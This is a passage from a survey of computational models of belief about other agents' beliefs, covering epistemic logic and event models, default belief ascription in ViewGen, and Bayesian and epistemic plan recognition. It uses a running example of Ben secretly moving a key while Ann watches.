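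Bolander also points out that in a standard event model for the Sally-Anne task, the event in which Anne moves the marble includes the fact that Sally doesn't see it. If Sally stays in the room, updating with the same event still gives her a false belief about where the marble is, even though Anne moved it in front of her.

Bolander's solution is to record who is watching whom as a fact in each world, and to let the arrows between events depend on it. Ben's move now needs only two events, "Ben moves the key" and "nothing happens". Ann's arrow from "Ben moves the key" leads back to the same event if she is watching him and to "nothing happens" if she isn't. Before the move, the model has two worlds, both with the key in the drawer. Ann is watching in the actual world, but Ben's arrow leads from it to the world where she isn't. Combining the two worlds with the two events gives four pairs.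 One pair can't be reached from the actual world by following arrows, so the program can delete it. The other three are w0, w1 and w2.

In this version, the designer only has to state that Ann started watching without Ben noticing and that Ben then moved the key, and doesn't have to work out the third-order belief in advance. The advantage grows with the number of agents. Bolander calculates that a general-purpose event of this kind for n agents would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 possible events in the standard format, or 513 for ten agents, compared with two in the new format.

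### How private events multiply worlds

Openly shared information usually shrinks a model by ruling out worlds, but private events can enlarge it, because the program has to keep the old worlds for the agents who think nothing has happened.

Baltag and colleagues show this with a puzzle about three children, A, B and C, who have been playing in mud. A and B have dirty faces and C has a clean one. Each child can see the others' faces but not their own, and they all know that at least one of them is dirty, which leaves seven possibilities. A and B then say they don't know whether they are dirty.

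- If everybody hears this, the seven worlds shrink to five. The possibility that only A is dirty drops out, because A would have seen two clean faces and known. The same goes for B.
- If C is asleep and suspects nothing, there are twelve worlds. Five are for A and B, who have learned something, and the original seven are for C.
- If C is only pretending to be asleep and suspects that they have talked, while they believe C is asleep, there are 24.

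The model of the key story can grow in the same way. Suppose Ann looks away for a moment, and Ben takes the key off the shelf and puts it in his pocket. Ann thinks nothing has happened, and Ben still thinks nobody is watching. The model now needs five worlds instead of three. In the two new worlds the key is in Ben's pocket, and Ann saw the earlier move in one but not the other. All three old worlds must stay because Ann still believes that w0 is actual, and the paths from w0 lead to w1 and w2.

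A private event with two alternatives can at most double the number of worlds, but ten in a row could multiply it by 1,024. Preconditions rule out some pairs of worlds and events, and a program can merge worlds that agree on the facts and on everybody's beliefs, but these reductions don't remove the problem in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), checking a formula that involves such events is PSPACE-complete, which very probably means that no method is fast in every case. With public announcements alone, the time grows only polynomially. The difficulty matters most for programs that plan with these models, since they have to try many sequences of events.

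### Agents that reason perfectly

If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every world where p is true. So in these models an agent who believes p also believes q, however long the proof and however the arrows between worlds are drawn. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It implies, for example, that anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win.

The problem is worse for nested beliefs, because every agent also believes that the others reason perfectly. Suppose Ben believes that somebody has left footprints under the window, that only Ann has been outside, and that anyone standing there could see him move the key. It follows that Ann could see him. A real person in Ben's position might not draw this conclusion, and Ann might be counting on that. In a Kripke model Ben has to draw it, and if Ann believes that he holds all three beliefs, she has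 to believe that he has drawn it.

Because of such idealisations, *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether epistemic logic can model how real agents reason about each other. A Kripke model of a child who had followed a false-belief story would predict the right answer at every order, but most of the children in Arslan and colleagues' experiment failed at second order.

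Bolander replies that the aim is to build a reasoning engine for artificial agents, and that it doesn't matter whether people reason the same way. I think this answer is fair when the question is what the agents should conclude from what they have seen, but weaker when a robot has to predict what people will do.

*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) models belief without possible worlds. An agent has a set of initial beliefs, stored as sentences, and a process for deriving more. It believes what it can derive, which may be only some of what follows from its initial beliefs. If Ben's derivation rules can't combine three premises, he can believe all three facts about the window and still think nobody saw him.

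Konolige's deduction model allows for imperfect reasoners, but somebody has to supply the sentences for each agent's view, including nested views such as John's view of Sue's view of Kim's beliefs. Ballim and colleagues object that there is no effective method for working out what a nested view contains. They also argue that no finite amount of conversation could prove that somebody else reasons even by the simplest rule, from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", so a program has to assume the rule by default. Kripke models, by contrast, provide every order of belief at once, but only for perfect reasoners.

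### Specifying the whole model at the start

Someone has to specify all the worlds and arrows in a Kripke model before a program can use it. This is easy in the key story, where two people start out agreeing about everything relevant, but harder for a robot that meets two strangers halfway through an argument. If an agent is unsure about ten independent yes-or-no facts, the model needs 1,024 worlds even before it includes anyone's beliefs about anyone else.

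A designer also can't leave part of the model unspecified. If Ben has no idea whether Ann saw the move, the model needs a world where she did and a world where she didn't. If he also has no idea whether she thinks he noticed her, the model needs more worlds.

Ballim and colleagues make a related objection to earlier dialogue programs, which were designed on the assumption that all the divisions between different agents' beliefs were in place before any reasoning began. The objection applies only partly to Kripke models. A program can wait until someone asks a question to follow the arrows, so it doesn't have to store the answer, but the arrows already determine the answer.

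One reply is to start with a single world and add others as events occur. Bolander's general-purpose events make this practical for stories about who saw what, and Dissing and Bolander's robot uses neural networks to turn sensor input into descriptions of such events. The approach works best when the program has been watching from the beginning, and helps less with opinions that people formed before they arrived.

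### Learning that one was wrong

Suppose somebody truthfully announces to Ann and Ben, after the move, that Ann believes the key is on the shelf. The plain update deletes every world where this is false. In w1 and w2, Ann believes the key is in the drawer, so only w0 is left. Ben's only arrow from w0 led to w1, so he now has none.

An agent with no arrows considers no worlds possible, so every proposition is vacuously true in all the worlds he considers possible, and he believes everything. Ben therefore believes both that the key is on the shelf and that it is in the drawer. Ann's arrow still leads from w0 to itself, so she believes that Ben believes every proposition. The original model satisfied condition D, but the updated model does not. In the version of the mud puzzle where C sleeps through the conversation, C also has no possible worlds left when A and B later announce that they know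 whether they are dirty.

Plausibility models let agents revise their beliefs when new information contradicts them. For each agent, worlds that the agent can't tell apart with its current information are grouped together, and the agent ranks the worlds in each group from most to least plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked worlds of the group that contains the actual world. If new information rules out all of those top-ranked worlds, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that remain in the group.

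In the key story, Ben's information doesn't distinguish w0 from w1, but he ranks w1 higher because he thinks nobody is watching. He knows that he moved the key, so his information separates w2 from w0 and w1. In w0, Ann can rule out the other worlds. If she missed the move, she can't tell w1 from w2, and she ranks w2 higher. All the beliefs are the same as in the original model. But when the announcement removes w1 and w2, w0 is still possible for Ben, and he correctly concludes that Ann knows where the key is.

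In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, agents rank possible events as well as worlds by plausibility. The update ranks the new worlds by their events first and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties. Ben considers an unwatched move more plausible than a watched one, so he now ranks w1 above w0.

Agents can also respond more cautiously to news they don't fully trust, by changing the ranking without deleting anything. Van Benthem studies such rules in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*. If an unreliable neighbour tells Ben that Ann was at the window, Ben can rank w0 above w1 but keep both. If he later finds out that the neighbour made it up, he can go back to believing that nobody saw him. Bolander's two-event method has no such ranking, and Bolander says it would need one to handle lies and the correction of false beliefs.

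Agents can still fall back only on worlds that are in the model. In the version of the story without the window, Ann eventually opens the drawer and finds it empty. She gives up w2, falls back on w1 and concludes that the key is on the shelf. She reaches the right answer only because the model includes no other place for the key. If it also included a world in which the key was in Ben's pocket, she would have to decide which world was more plausible, and the logic doesn't determine how she should rank them.

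## Constructing another agent's beliefs from one's own

The designer of a possible-worlds model has to decide in advance what every agent considers possible. People need much less information to deal with strangers. Someone who asks a passer-by the way to the station assumes that he knows what trains are, without any evidence about him in particular. Wilks (1985), in *Relevance, Points of View and Dialogue Modelling*, gives a similar example. He assumes that the person he is talking to believes, as he does, that the Earth is round, though he has probably never had direct evidence that the person believes this.

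Under default ascription, a system assumes that another agent shares its beliefs unless there is contrary evidence. Lee and Wilks apply this rule to any belief the system holds. The rule depends on the system being able to recognise contrary evidence, and for some beliefs it gives the wrong answer even when no such evidence exists.

### The push-down algorithm

Wilks and Bien's system keeps a separate store for each person or thing it knows about. A person's store has the same dividing line as the record on Frank, and the beliefs the system attributes to that person go above the line. The system also keeps stores for groups, substances, countries and a person's car. Only agents can have views of other things, so the system can work out Jim's view of the oil crisis but not the reverse.

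The system has to decide where to store each incoming sentence. Wilks and Bien use what they call a scatter-gun strategy, which puts "Frank is coming tomorrow" in both the user's store and Frank's. The system also has to decide how many layers of viewpoint to use when interpreting the sentence. Someone listening to an algebra lecture can usually ignore the lecturer's motives and needs no layer for him. In ordinary conversation, the standard choice is one layer for the speaker, followed by layers for the people mentioned.

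Suppose the system needs the user's view of Frank. It constructs this by pushing its store for Frank down into its store for the user:

1. It starts with everything in its own store for Frank.
2. It looks among the user's beliefs for any that mention Frank.
3. It adds those to what it has on Frank.
4. If an added belief contradicts one that was there already, the added one replaces it. Everything else stays.

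In Wilks and Bien's example, the store for Frank has three entries: Frank believes that vitamin C cures colds, Frank believes that the user likes him, and Frank dislikes the user. The store for the user has six entries.

| In the store for the user | What happens |
|---|---|
| Frank believes vitamin C cures colds | It enters, but only repeats what is there |
| The user dislikes Frank | It enters, and contradicts nothing |
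| Frank dislikes the system | It enters, and contradicts nothing |
| Frank likes the user | It enters and replaces "Frank dislikes the user" |
| Vitamin C does not cure colds | It stays out, because it doesn't mention Frank |
| The user is an alcoholic | It stays out, because it is the system's belief and not the user's |

According to the result, the user thinks that Frank trusts vitamin C, likes the user and dislikes the system. The user also dislikes Frank, but thinks Frank believes that the user likes him.

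That last belief is a guess, because the system had no information about whether the user thinks Frank has noticed the dislike. It believed that Frank hadn't noticed, found nothing in the user's beliefs to contradict this, and assumed that the user agreed. If the user and Frank argued last week, the system will be wrong until someone tells it about the argument.

The system can now repeat the operation with its store of beliefs about itself, which gives it the user's view of Frank's view of the system. "Frank dislikes the system" moves inwards again, and this belief leads the system to offer to leave in the opening dialogue.

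### Beliefs that stay behind

Constructing a nested view takes work, and a conversation may need the same one several times. Wilks and Bien therefore let any belief that moved into the store for Frank without contradicting anything stay there after the system dismantles the view. They call this percolation. A flag in the store shows whether the system has constructed the same nesting recently, so that it doesn't repeat the work.

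The saving is limited because the system moves different beliefs for different topics. If it has worked out Reagan's view of Begin's view of oil, the flag shows that those viewpoints have been combined, but the system may not yet have moved any of the beliefs it needs for Reagan's view of Begin's view of Saudi Arabia.

A more serious problem with percolation is that it leaves "Frank dislikes the system" in the store for Frank, with no sign that this was the user's opinion. That store is supposed to contain what the system itself believes about him. In the dialogue, the system truthfully says it doesn't know whether Frank dislikes it. If somebody asks again the next day, it will find that statement in the store and say yes, although it has learned nothing new about Frank.

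Wilks and Bien know that percolation produces unsupported beliefs and think this may be realistic. Their indirect evidence that human memory does something similar is the sleeper effect, in which people come to accept a claim after forgetting that it came from a source they distrusted. Percolation may well be a good model of how people come to accept gossip as fact, but that is a poor reason to build it into a program that people rely on for answers.

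Their one firm limit is that a belief that replaced another must not remain afterwards. Otherwise "Frank likes the user" would permanently replace the system's own belief that he doesn't, and the system would change its beliefs about people merely by working out what others think of them. They also suggest that words like "but" might stop a belief from percolating, as in "Frank thinks you're crazy, but I don't."

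A program could avoid the problem by storing the whole nested view under the user's name, but Wilks and Bien don't want to store nested views. In Lee and Wilks's later system, adopting another agent's belief is a separate step, which an agent can take only if it trusts the other agent and holds no contrary belief.

### How ViewGen organises beliefs

ViewGen, a program developed from this design, stores beliefs in two types of nested box. A topic environment contains propositions about one subject, and a viewpoint contains one agent's beliefs, grouped into topic environments. The outermost box is always the system's own viewpoint. Ballim and colleagues put a proposition into a topic environment if it mentions the topic by name, so "an elephant is larger than an atom" goes into both the elephant and atom environments.

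If the topic is a person, the environment can also contain that person's viewpoint. In one example, the system's environment for John contains the beliefs that he is a man and is six feet tall. It also contains John's viewpoint, which has its own environment for the Earth, with the belief that the Earth is flat. The nested viewpoint separates John's beliefs from the system's beliefs about him, as the line does in Wilks and Bien's stores.

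ViewGen normally stores only those of another agent's beliefs that differ from its own. It has no entry for John's belief that Paris is in France, and constructs that belief from its own if a question requires it. This saves space, since a system with a million beliefs that modeled a thousand people would otherwise need a billion entries, nearly all of them copies of its own beliefs.

Suppose ViewGen is acting as a medical adviser. It believes that John is six feet tall and not healthy, and that John believes he is healthy. To construct John's view of himself, it tries to add both of its own beliefs about him to his viewpoint. It adds the belief about his height, but John's belief that he is healthy blocks the other. The system concludes that John thinks he is six feet tall and healthy, so it can predict, for example, that he may not see the point of taking his medicine.

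A system can also use its model of a listener's beliefs to choose its words. *Your Metaphor or Mine*, by Wilks, Barnden and Wang, describes a system that knows pigs are clean. It can still tell John that somebody is a pig, because it expects him to interpret the remark using his belief that pigs are dirty.

Afzal Ballim wrote two versions of ViewGen in the programming language Prolog, according to Wilks and Hartley's *Belief Ascription and Model Generative Reasoning*, and Lee and Wilks also used Prolog for their version. These papers work through examples, but none compares the beliefs that the program ascribes to people with what those people actually believe. The examples therefore show that default ascription can give sensible answers, but not how often it does. Lee and Wilks planned to derive a testable set of beliefs from a small collection of medical texts.

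### Recognising contrary evidence

John's belief that he is healthy directly contradicts the system's belief that he is not. Most conflicts are harder for a program to find. If the system's belief were "John is sick", neither sentence would contain a "not", and ViewGen would need the information that nobody can be both sick and healthy. A belief that Frank's eyes are blue blocks the belief that they are green only if the program has the information that eye colour has a single value. In Wilks and Bien's example, the system believes John is married to Mary, while Fred says John is married to Rita. Fred's statement overrides the system's belief only if there is a rule that nobody has two spouses.

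Beliefs can also conflict in combination. Suppose the system believes that the brass key is Ben's and that all of Ben's keys are in the kitchen, while Ann believes the brass key is in the car. She could consistently accept either of the system's beliefs, but not both. Ballim and colleagues say that a program often needs to check for such combinations. When it finds one, it must choose which belief to leave out. If it misses a conflict of any of these types, it will ascribe contradictory beliefs to someone whose own beliefs may be consistent.

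Lee and Wilks write default ascription as an operator that a planning program can use. For agent 1 to ascribe the proposition p to agent 2, two conditions must hold:

- B(1, p): agent 1 believes p.
- B(1, not B(2, not p)): agent 1 believes that agent 2 does not believe the opposite.

The effect is B(1, B(2, p)). Taken literally, the second condition is stricter than the rule in words, which only requires that there be no contrary evidence. The condition requires agent 1 to have a belief about what agent 2 doesn't believe. The two are equivalent if the program treats anything it can't establish as false, which is how Prolog normally handles "not".

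### Expertise, secrets and self-knowledge

Under the default rule, a woman who knows how many fillings she has could conclude that her bus driver knows too, because the driver has no belief that contradicts hers. Ballim and colleagues call beliefs like this atypical, and include technical expertise, secrets and self-knowledge among them. They reverse the default for atypical beliefs, so the system ascribes one to another person only if it has a reason to, for instance that the person is the woman's dentist.

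Copying the system's beliefs to another agent by default causes problems with self-knowledge, because each knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Wilks and Bien point out that a system that doesn't know how many teeth Frank has should still assume that Frank knows, but it has no number to copy. When the system works out Frank's view of the system, the default would give Frank everything the system knows about itself. Wilks and Bien suggest that the system could instead start from what it thinks the average person believes about it, but they say that the question needs more thought.

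ViewGen handles atypical beliefs with lambda expressions, a notation for functions. The expression λx. Cure-for(x) stands for the function that takes a disease, x, and returns its cure. Wilks and Hartley's example is essentially:

Cure-for(tuberculosis) = (λx. Cure-for(x))(tuberculosis)

This says that the cure for tuberculosis is whatever the function returns for tuberculosis. Anybody can believe that, because it is trivially true. To learn anything from it, an agent has to evaluate the expression, and ViewGen allows this only in the viewpoints of people with the right expertise. In a doctor's viewpoint, the first evaluation might return "a sulfonamide drug", and a second might return a particular one. (The example is about logic, not medicine, and doctors normally treat tuberculosis with other drugs.)

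A layman can therefore believe that Mary is taking the cure for tuberculosis without knowing which drug it is. The system can safely ascribe this belief to him because the belief doesn't include the drug's name. Likewise, the bus driver can believe that the woman has some number of fillings, but only she and her dentist can work out the number.

This is also useful when another agent knows more than the system. In the version of the key story without the window, Ann eventually finds the drawer empty and suspects that Ben knows where the key is. She can't ascribe a particular belief to him, such as that it is on the shelf, because she doesn't know where it is herself. But she can believe that he can evaluate "the location of the key", which gives her enough reason to ask him or watch where he goes.

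### Stereotypes

Default ascription starts from the system's own beliefs, so a system without medical training can't use it to work out what a doctor knows. Lee and Wilks add a second rule, which lets the system ascribe a stereotype to any member of a class unless there is contrary evidence. A stereotype is a set of attitudes that members of the class typically have. If the system believes that John is a doctor, it ascribes expert medical knowledge to him. Stereotypes can also include goals, such as curing patients, which default ascription cannot provide.

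Wilks and Bien use a similar idea to save space. A store for educated people in general contains the belief that the Earth is round, so the system doesn't have to repeat it in the store for each person. It adds an entry only for someone like John, whose belief is unusual.

Ascribing beliefs by stereotype depends on classifying the person correctly. If the system takes John for a medical doctor and he turns out to have a doctorate in philosophy, it will have to retract many of the beliefs about pharmacology that it ascribed to him. The stereotype rule can also conflict with the default rule. Suppose the system meets a member of a flat-earth society who hasn't yet mentioned the Earth. Under the default rule, it would ascribe to him the belief that the Earth is round, but under the stereotype rule, the belief that it is flat. Whichever rule the system applies first produces a belief that blocks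 the other. The stereotype rule should presumably come first, since it uses information about this particular person, but Lee and Wilks's wording of the rules doesn't specify the order.

Both rules also treat ascription as all or nothing, although it is often unclear how likely somebody is to know a fact. For example, most adults know the capital of France, but fewer know Australia's. Jameson (1995), in *Logic Is Not Enough*, argues that logical approaches generally don't deal adequately with this uncertainty. He represents it with probabilities in a Bayesian network, which can be combined with a logical system that reasons about beliefs.

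### Choosing which beliefs to consider

A program with a million beliefs can't try to ascribe all of them to another agent every time that agent speaks, so it has to select the relevant ones. Ballim and colleagues call a program zealous if it checks which topics a proposition is relevant to as soon as the proposition arrives, and lazy if it waits until it needs to reason about a topic and then looks for relevant propositions.

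ViewGen zealously collects propositions that mention the topic by name. If the topic is John, it immediately adds "John's wife is seriously ill" to the environment for John. Wilks and Bien had used the same test and called it far too naive, because people often refer to things by description. If John is Peter's father, "Peter's father is seriously ill" is as relevant as "John is seriously ill", but it doesn't contain John's name. Ballim and colleagues think a program should probably collect such propositions zealously too.

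They are more cautious about general facts. If John is a hospital patient, the proposition that patients are afraid of thalassemia, a blood disease, is relevant to him. But the system may know hundreds of things about patients and thousands about people, and copying them all into the environment for John would defeat the purpose of having one. They therefore suggest leaving such facts where they are until the system needs them. Weaker evidence can also wait, such as the fact that one unnamed patient on John's ward is afraid of thalassemia, which makes it only a little more likely that John is.

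Selecting beliefs by topic is worth the effort because ViewGen can reuse the resulting topic environment. Once it has collected its beliefs about Reagan, it can push the same collection into John's viewpoint, Bill's viewpoint, or John's view of Bill's viewpoint. It still has to check each belief for conflicts, but it doesn't have to search all its beliefs again.

### When agents disagree about who is who

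Agents can disagree about how many people there are, as well as about the properties of a person or thing. Suppose the system believes that Frank has green eyes and that Jim's father is a different man, who is tall and has blue eyes. Mary thinks that Frank is Jim's father. What should the system assume she believes about this one man?

The system could merge the two descriptions and leave out anything on which they conflict. Mary would then believe that the man is tall and have no opinion about his eyes. Ballim and colleagues think the system should usually give priority to one description instead, depending on how Mary came to make the mistake.

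- If she already knew Frank, and decided that he was Jim's father after hearing him talk to the boy, the system starts with what it knows about Frank. It then adds whatever it knows about Jim's father that doesn't conflict, so she thinks he is tall with green eyes.
- If she had met Jim's father several times without learning his name, and wrongly took him to be Frank, the system starts with Jim's father. She then thinks he is tall with blue eyes.

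Anything the system already knows about Mary's beliefs still takes priority. If she has said that the man's eyes are brown, the system does not attribute to her the belief that they are green or blue.

The opposite mistake is easier to handle. If Mary thinks that Frank and Jim's father are two people and the system thinks they are one, the system attributes to her two identical copies of its description of him. The copies can diverge as it learns more about what she believes. Wilks and Hartley wanted to use these methods in military planning, where an enemy's radar might show two ships as one and the planners need to know what the enemy believes about that single ship.

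### Conclusions without their grounds

Ballim and colleagues admit that their program, ViewGen, can ascribe a conclusion to somebody who rejects the reason for it. Suppose Ben runs ViewGen in the version of the key story without the window. He believes that the key is on the shelf, and has inferred that looking in the drawer would be pointless for anyone who wants the key. He has also recorded that Ann believes the key is in the drawer. When he constructs her viewpoint, her belief blocks "the key is on the shelf". But it doesn't directly contradict "looking in the drawer is pointless", so he ascribes that belief to her.

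Ben then concludes that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and that there is no point in looking there. If he uses this to predict what she will do, he may expect her to stay where she is and be surprised when she walks to the drawer. A program could detect this particular conflict with an extra rule about keys and looking, but it would need similar rules for every conclusion it might draw.

Truth-maintenance systems offer a more general solution. They record which beliefs each conclusion depends on, and withdraw the conclusion if the program gives up any of those beliefs. With such a record, ViewGen could check whether Ann accepts the grounds for a belief before ascribing it to her. Ballim and colleagues say it should do this in principle, but doesn't yet.

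### The default rule in the key story

Suppose that, in the version with the window, Ann uses default ascription to work out what Ben believes. She believes the key is on the shelf, has no evidence that he disagrees, and correctly concludes that he believes it too.

She then considers where Ben thinks she believes the key is. Nesting the belief one layer deeper gives B(Ann, B(Ben, B(Ann, shelf))), which is wrong because Ben thinks she was fooled. She would therefore not think to pretend to search the drawer.

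Marking some beliefs as secrets doesn't solve this. Ann can mark the fact that she was at the window as a secret, so that she doesn't ascribe it to Ben. But in her model of him, Ben still believes that the key is on the shelf, and by default he will assume that she agrees. She could also mark the key's location as something that Ben is keeping from her. She would then no longer wrongly conclude that he expects her to look on the shelf, but she would have no idea where he thinks she will look.

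Even recording that Ben did not see her isn't enough by itself. "Ben did not see me" describes what he saw and doesn't contradict "Ben believes that I believe the key is on the shelf". To connect the two, Ann needs to reason that he thinks she missed the move, and that someone who missed it would still believe what she believed before. The default rule includes nothing about perception or beliefs persisting over time.

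ViewGen's way of saving space makes this harder. Before the move, Ben and Ann both believe the key is in the drawer. Since they agree, a program run by Ben would normally have no entry for Ann's belief. When Ben moves the key, the program changes his belief to "on the shelf" and no longer has any record of what Ann believed. If then asked where Ann thinks the key is, it will answer "on the shelf", even in the version without the window. Children under four make the same mistake in the Sally-Anne task. To avoid it, the program has to detect at the moment of the move that Ann is away, and write the old belief into her viewpoint before it changes Ben's. The possible-worlds model does the equivalent by keeping w2, the world where nobody has moved the key.

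Suppose Ann records one exception of this type, that Ben believes she believes the key is in the drawer. Her third-order belief is now correct. If she then considers where Ben thinks she thinks he believes the key is, the default rule copies "in the drawer" from the previous order, which gives the correct answer there and at every higher order. One belief about the key and one exception therefore give her the same answers as the model with three worlds and six arrows, provided that something other than the default rule leads her to record the exception.

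## Inferring goals and intentions from actions

Default ascription doesn't work for goals, because agents drop a goal once they achieve it. Lee and Wilks add that many goals belong to a particular role. A customer at a station counter probably wants a ticket, but the clerk doesn't. A stereotype can suggest that the customer wants a ticket, but a program usually has to watch what he does to find out where he is going.

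Plan recognition is inferring an agent's goals and plan from its observed actions. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) distinguishes three situations. In keyhole recognition, the agent doesn't know that anyone is trying to recognise its plan, like Ben when Ann watches him through the window. In intended recognition, the agent does know, like most people in conversation. In obstructed recognition, the agent knows and tries to prevent recognition, as Ann does if she rummages in the drawer to mislead Ben.

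### Finding a plan that explains an action

Lee and Wilks's version of ViewGen uses one planner both to make its own plans and to recognise other agents' plans. When another agent acts, the program does the following:

1. It collects the goals that it could ascribe to the agent, for instance from a stereotype.
2. It searches for a plan that contains the observed action and achieves at least one of those goals.
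3. It ascribes to the agent the goals that the plan achieves and the actions in the plan.

In the version of the key story without the window, Ann comes back and walks to the drawer while Ben watches. To explain her action, ViewGen runs the planner inside Ben's viewpoint of Ann, where the key is in the drawer. The planner finds that Ann can walk to the drawer, open it and take the key. Ben ascribes this goal and plan to her, although he knows that the plan will fail because the key is on the shelf. If the planner used Ben's own beliefs, it could not explain Ann's walk to the drawer as an attempt to get the key.

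If the plan depends on a belief that Ann's viewpoint doesn't yet contain, such as whether the drawer is unlocked, the planner adds a default ascription as a step. The search therefore produces both physical actions by Ann and "mental acts" by ViewGen.

The procedure works the same way with more deeply nested beliefs. In the version with the window, Ann can test her pretence by running the recognition procedure on the beliefs she thinks Ben attributes to her. According to those beliefs, the key is in the drawer, so rummaging in the drawer looks like an attempt to get it, and she can expect to fool him. Taylor says that deeply nested beliefs seem useful only for this sort of reasoning, such as recognising someone's plan to have a different plan recognised.

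One weakness is that a planner can fit almost any action into a plan for almost any goal. If Ann walks to the drawer, then changes direction and fetches a glass of water, the planner can treat the whole route as a plan to get water. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, a later paper on ViewGen, handles such detours by having the program plan again. If it finds a shorter plan for the same goal, it ascribes further goals to Ann, such as not waking the dog, to explain the detour.

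This may produce a sensible explanation of the actions, but it doesn't show how likely that explanation is compared with others. There can also be very many to compare. Albrecht and Stone report that the number of possible plans often grows exponentially when actions form complex hierarchies.

### Weighing beliefs and goals together

A planner starts with beliefs and goals and works out what to do. Bayesian inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as a model of how people understand each other, reasons in the opposite direction:

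P(beliefs, goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goals) × P(beliefs, goals)

The last term, the prior, is how likely the observer considered each combination of beliefs and goals before seeing the actions. The term before it, the likelihood, comes from a planner that usually, but not always, chooses good actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms for each combination, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

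For example, Carol walks to a drawer that she knows contains a pen. She wants either the pen or a key, with probability 0.5 each. Independently of what she wants, she believes either that the key is in the drawer or that it is on the shelf, also with probability 0.5 each. She walks to the drawer with probability 0.1 if she wants the key and believes it is on the shelf, and with probability 0.9 otherwise.

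| Carol wants | She believes the key is | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | In the drawer | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| The key | On the shelf | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| The pen | In the drawer | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| The pen | On the shelf | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of about 0.36 that she wants the key. Adding the first and third rows gives a probability of about 0.64 that she believes the key is in the drawer. Her walk to the drawer lowers the probability that she wants the key, because someone who wants the pen will go there whatever she believes about the key.

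The observer has to infer Carol's belief and goal together, because each affects what her walk shows about the other. An observer who assumed she believed the key was on the shelf would give a probability of only 0.1 that she wanted it, compared with 0.5 for one who assumed she believed it was in the drawer.

A program also needs to store the probability of each row, not just the two totals. Suppose Carol now says, truthfully, that she wants the key. Only the first two rows remain possible, and the probability that she believes it is in the drawer rises from 0.64 to 0.9. A program that had stored only the totals could not make this update.

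*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) applies joint inference to a more complicated case. A hungry student walks across a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, one of them hidden behind a building. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), so at least one is always missing. In one scene, the student passes the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat Korean food. The student evidently prefers Korean to Lebanese food, but probably likes Mexican food best and was hoping to find it, although no Mexican truck appears.

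Their program reaches this conclusion by trying many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs. For each, it works out how a mostly rational student would walk and how the student's beliefs would change as more of the campus came into view. Baker and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with ratings from 16 people. They also tested two simpler programs against these ratings, one that assumed the student knew where every truck was and one that allowed for false beliefs but never updated them.

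| Program | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint inference | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student's beliefs never change | 0.61 | 0.39 |

These results are good evidence that people consider beliefs and desires together. They don't show that either the people or the program were right, since the student was an animated shape with no beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later added what the agent perceives to the joint inference.

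The main practical difficulty is the number of possible combinations of belief, goal and starting situation. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) limits this number by dividing an agent's belief into a few equal portions of probability. With three portions and two boxes that might contain a key, there are only four possible beliefs, which are enough to show that the agent thinks one box is more likely than the other. The program can then check every combination.

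The same formula can include nested attitudes. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) jointly infers a person's goal and the person's mental model of the robot, so the robot can consider whether the person is acting oddly because they misunderstand what it will do. Recursive probabilistic planning extends this approach but requires much more computation.

### Recognising plans that rest on a mistake

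Alice buys a cake and sets off for a party, but she has the wrong address. An observer who knows the right one can see that her plan will fail and still recognise what she is trying to do. Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*. They call a plan like Alice's ill-formed because it achieves the goal according to the actor's beliefs but not the observer's. A plan that fails according to both is incoherent. Buying a cake and throwing it away, for example, would be an incoherent way to bring one to the party.

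A helpful observer has a reason to correct an actor whose plan is ill-formed, whereas an incoherent plan suggests that the observer has misunderstood the actor and should perhaps ask her a question.

In the version of the key story with the window, Ann might walk straight to the shelf and take the key. Her action fits neither definition. Ben believes that her plan will work, but in his model of Ann, she has no reason to think so. He should suspect that his model is wrong and that she saw him move the key.

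To rank possible goals, Shvo and colleagues run a planner twice for each goal, using the actor's presumed beliefs. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the cost of the first minus the cost of the second, the probability of the observations given the goal is approximately

P(observations | goal) = e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

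where β is a positive number that determines how strongly the program expects efficient behaviour. For example, let β be 1, and suppose that Ann has taken a few steps towards the drawer. If she wants the key, a plan with those steps takes five actions and one without them takes seven, so Δ is −2 and the probability is 0.88. If she wants a glass of water from the other side of the room, the numbers might be nine and five, which gives 0.02. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also turns the efficiency of actions into probabilities of goals, as a model of how an observer would read somebody's plan.

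Shvo and colleagues tested how much the beliefs an observer attributes to an agent matter when inferring its goal. In their test, Eve needs help and heads for the place where she thinks Alice is, but Alice has moved without Eve noticing. Bob watches and must work out which square on a grid Eve is heading for. They ran 20 versions of the problem with two different Bobs.

| What Bob believes about Eve | Correct after 10% of her actions | Correct after 30% |
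|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know that Alice moved | 90% | 100% |
| She knows where Alice is now | 10% | 15% |

The difference is very large, but the experiment gave each Bob his beliefs about Eve at the start, so neither had to infer what she believed from her movements or deal with any doubt about it. A Bob who was unsure could give some probability to each possibility and update both belief and goal, as in the Carol example. In the later paper *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith consider agents who have false beliefs about whether their own or other agents' plans will work.
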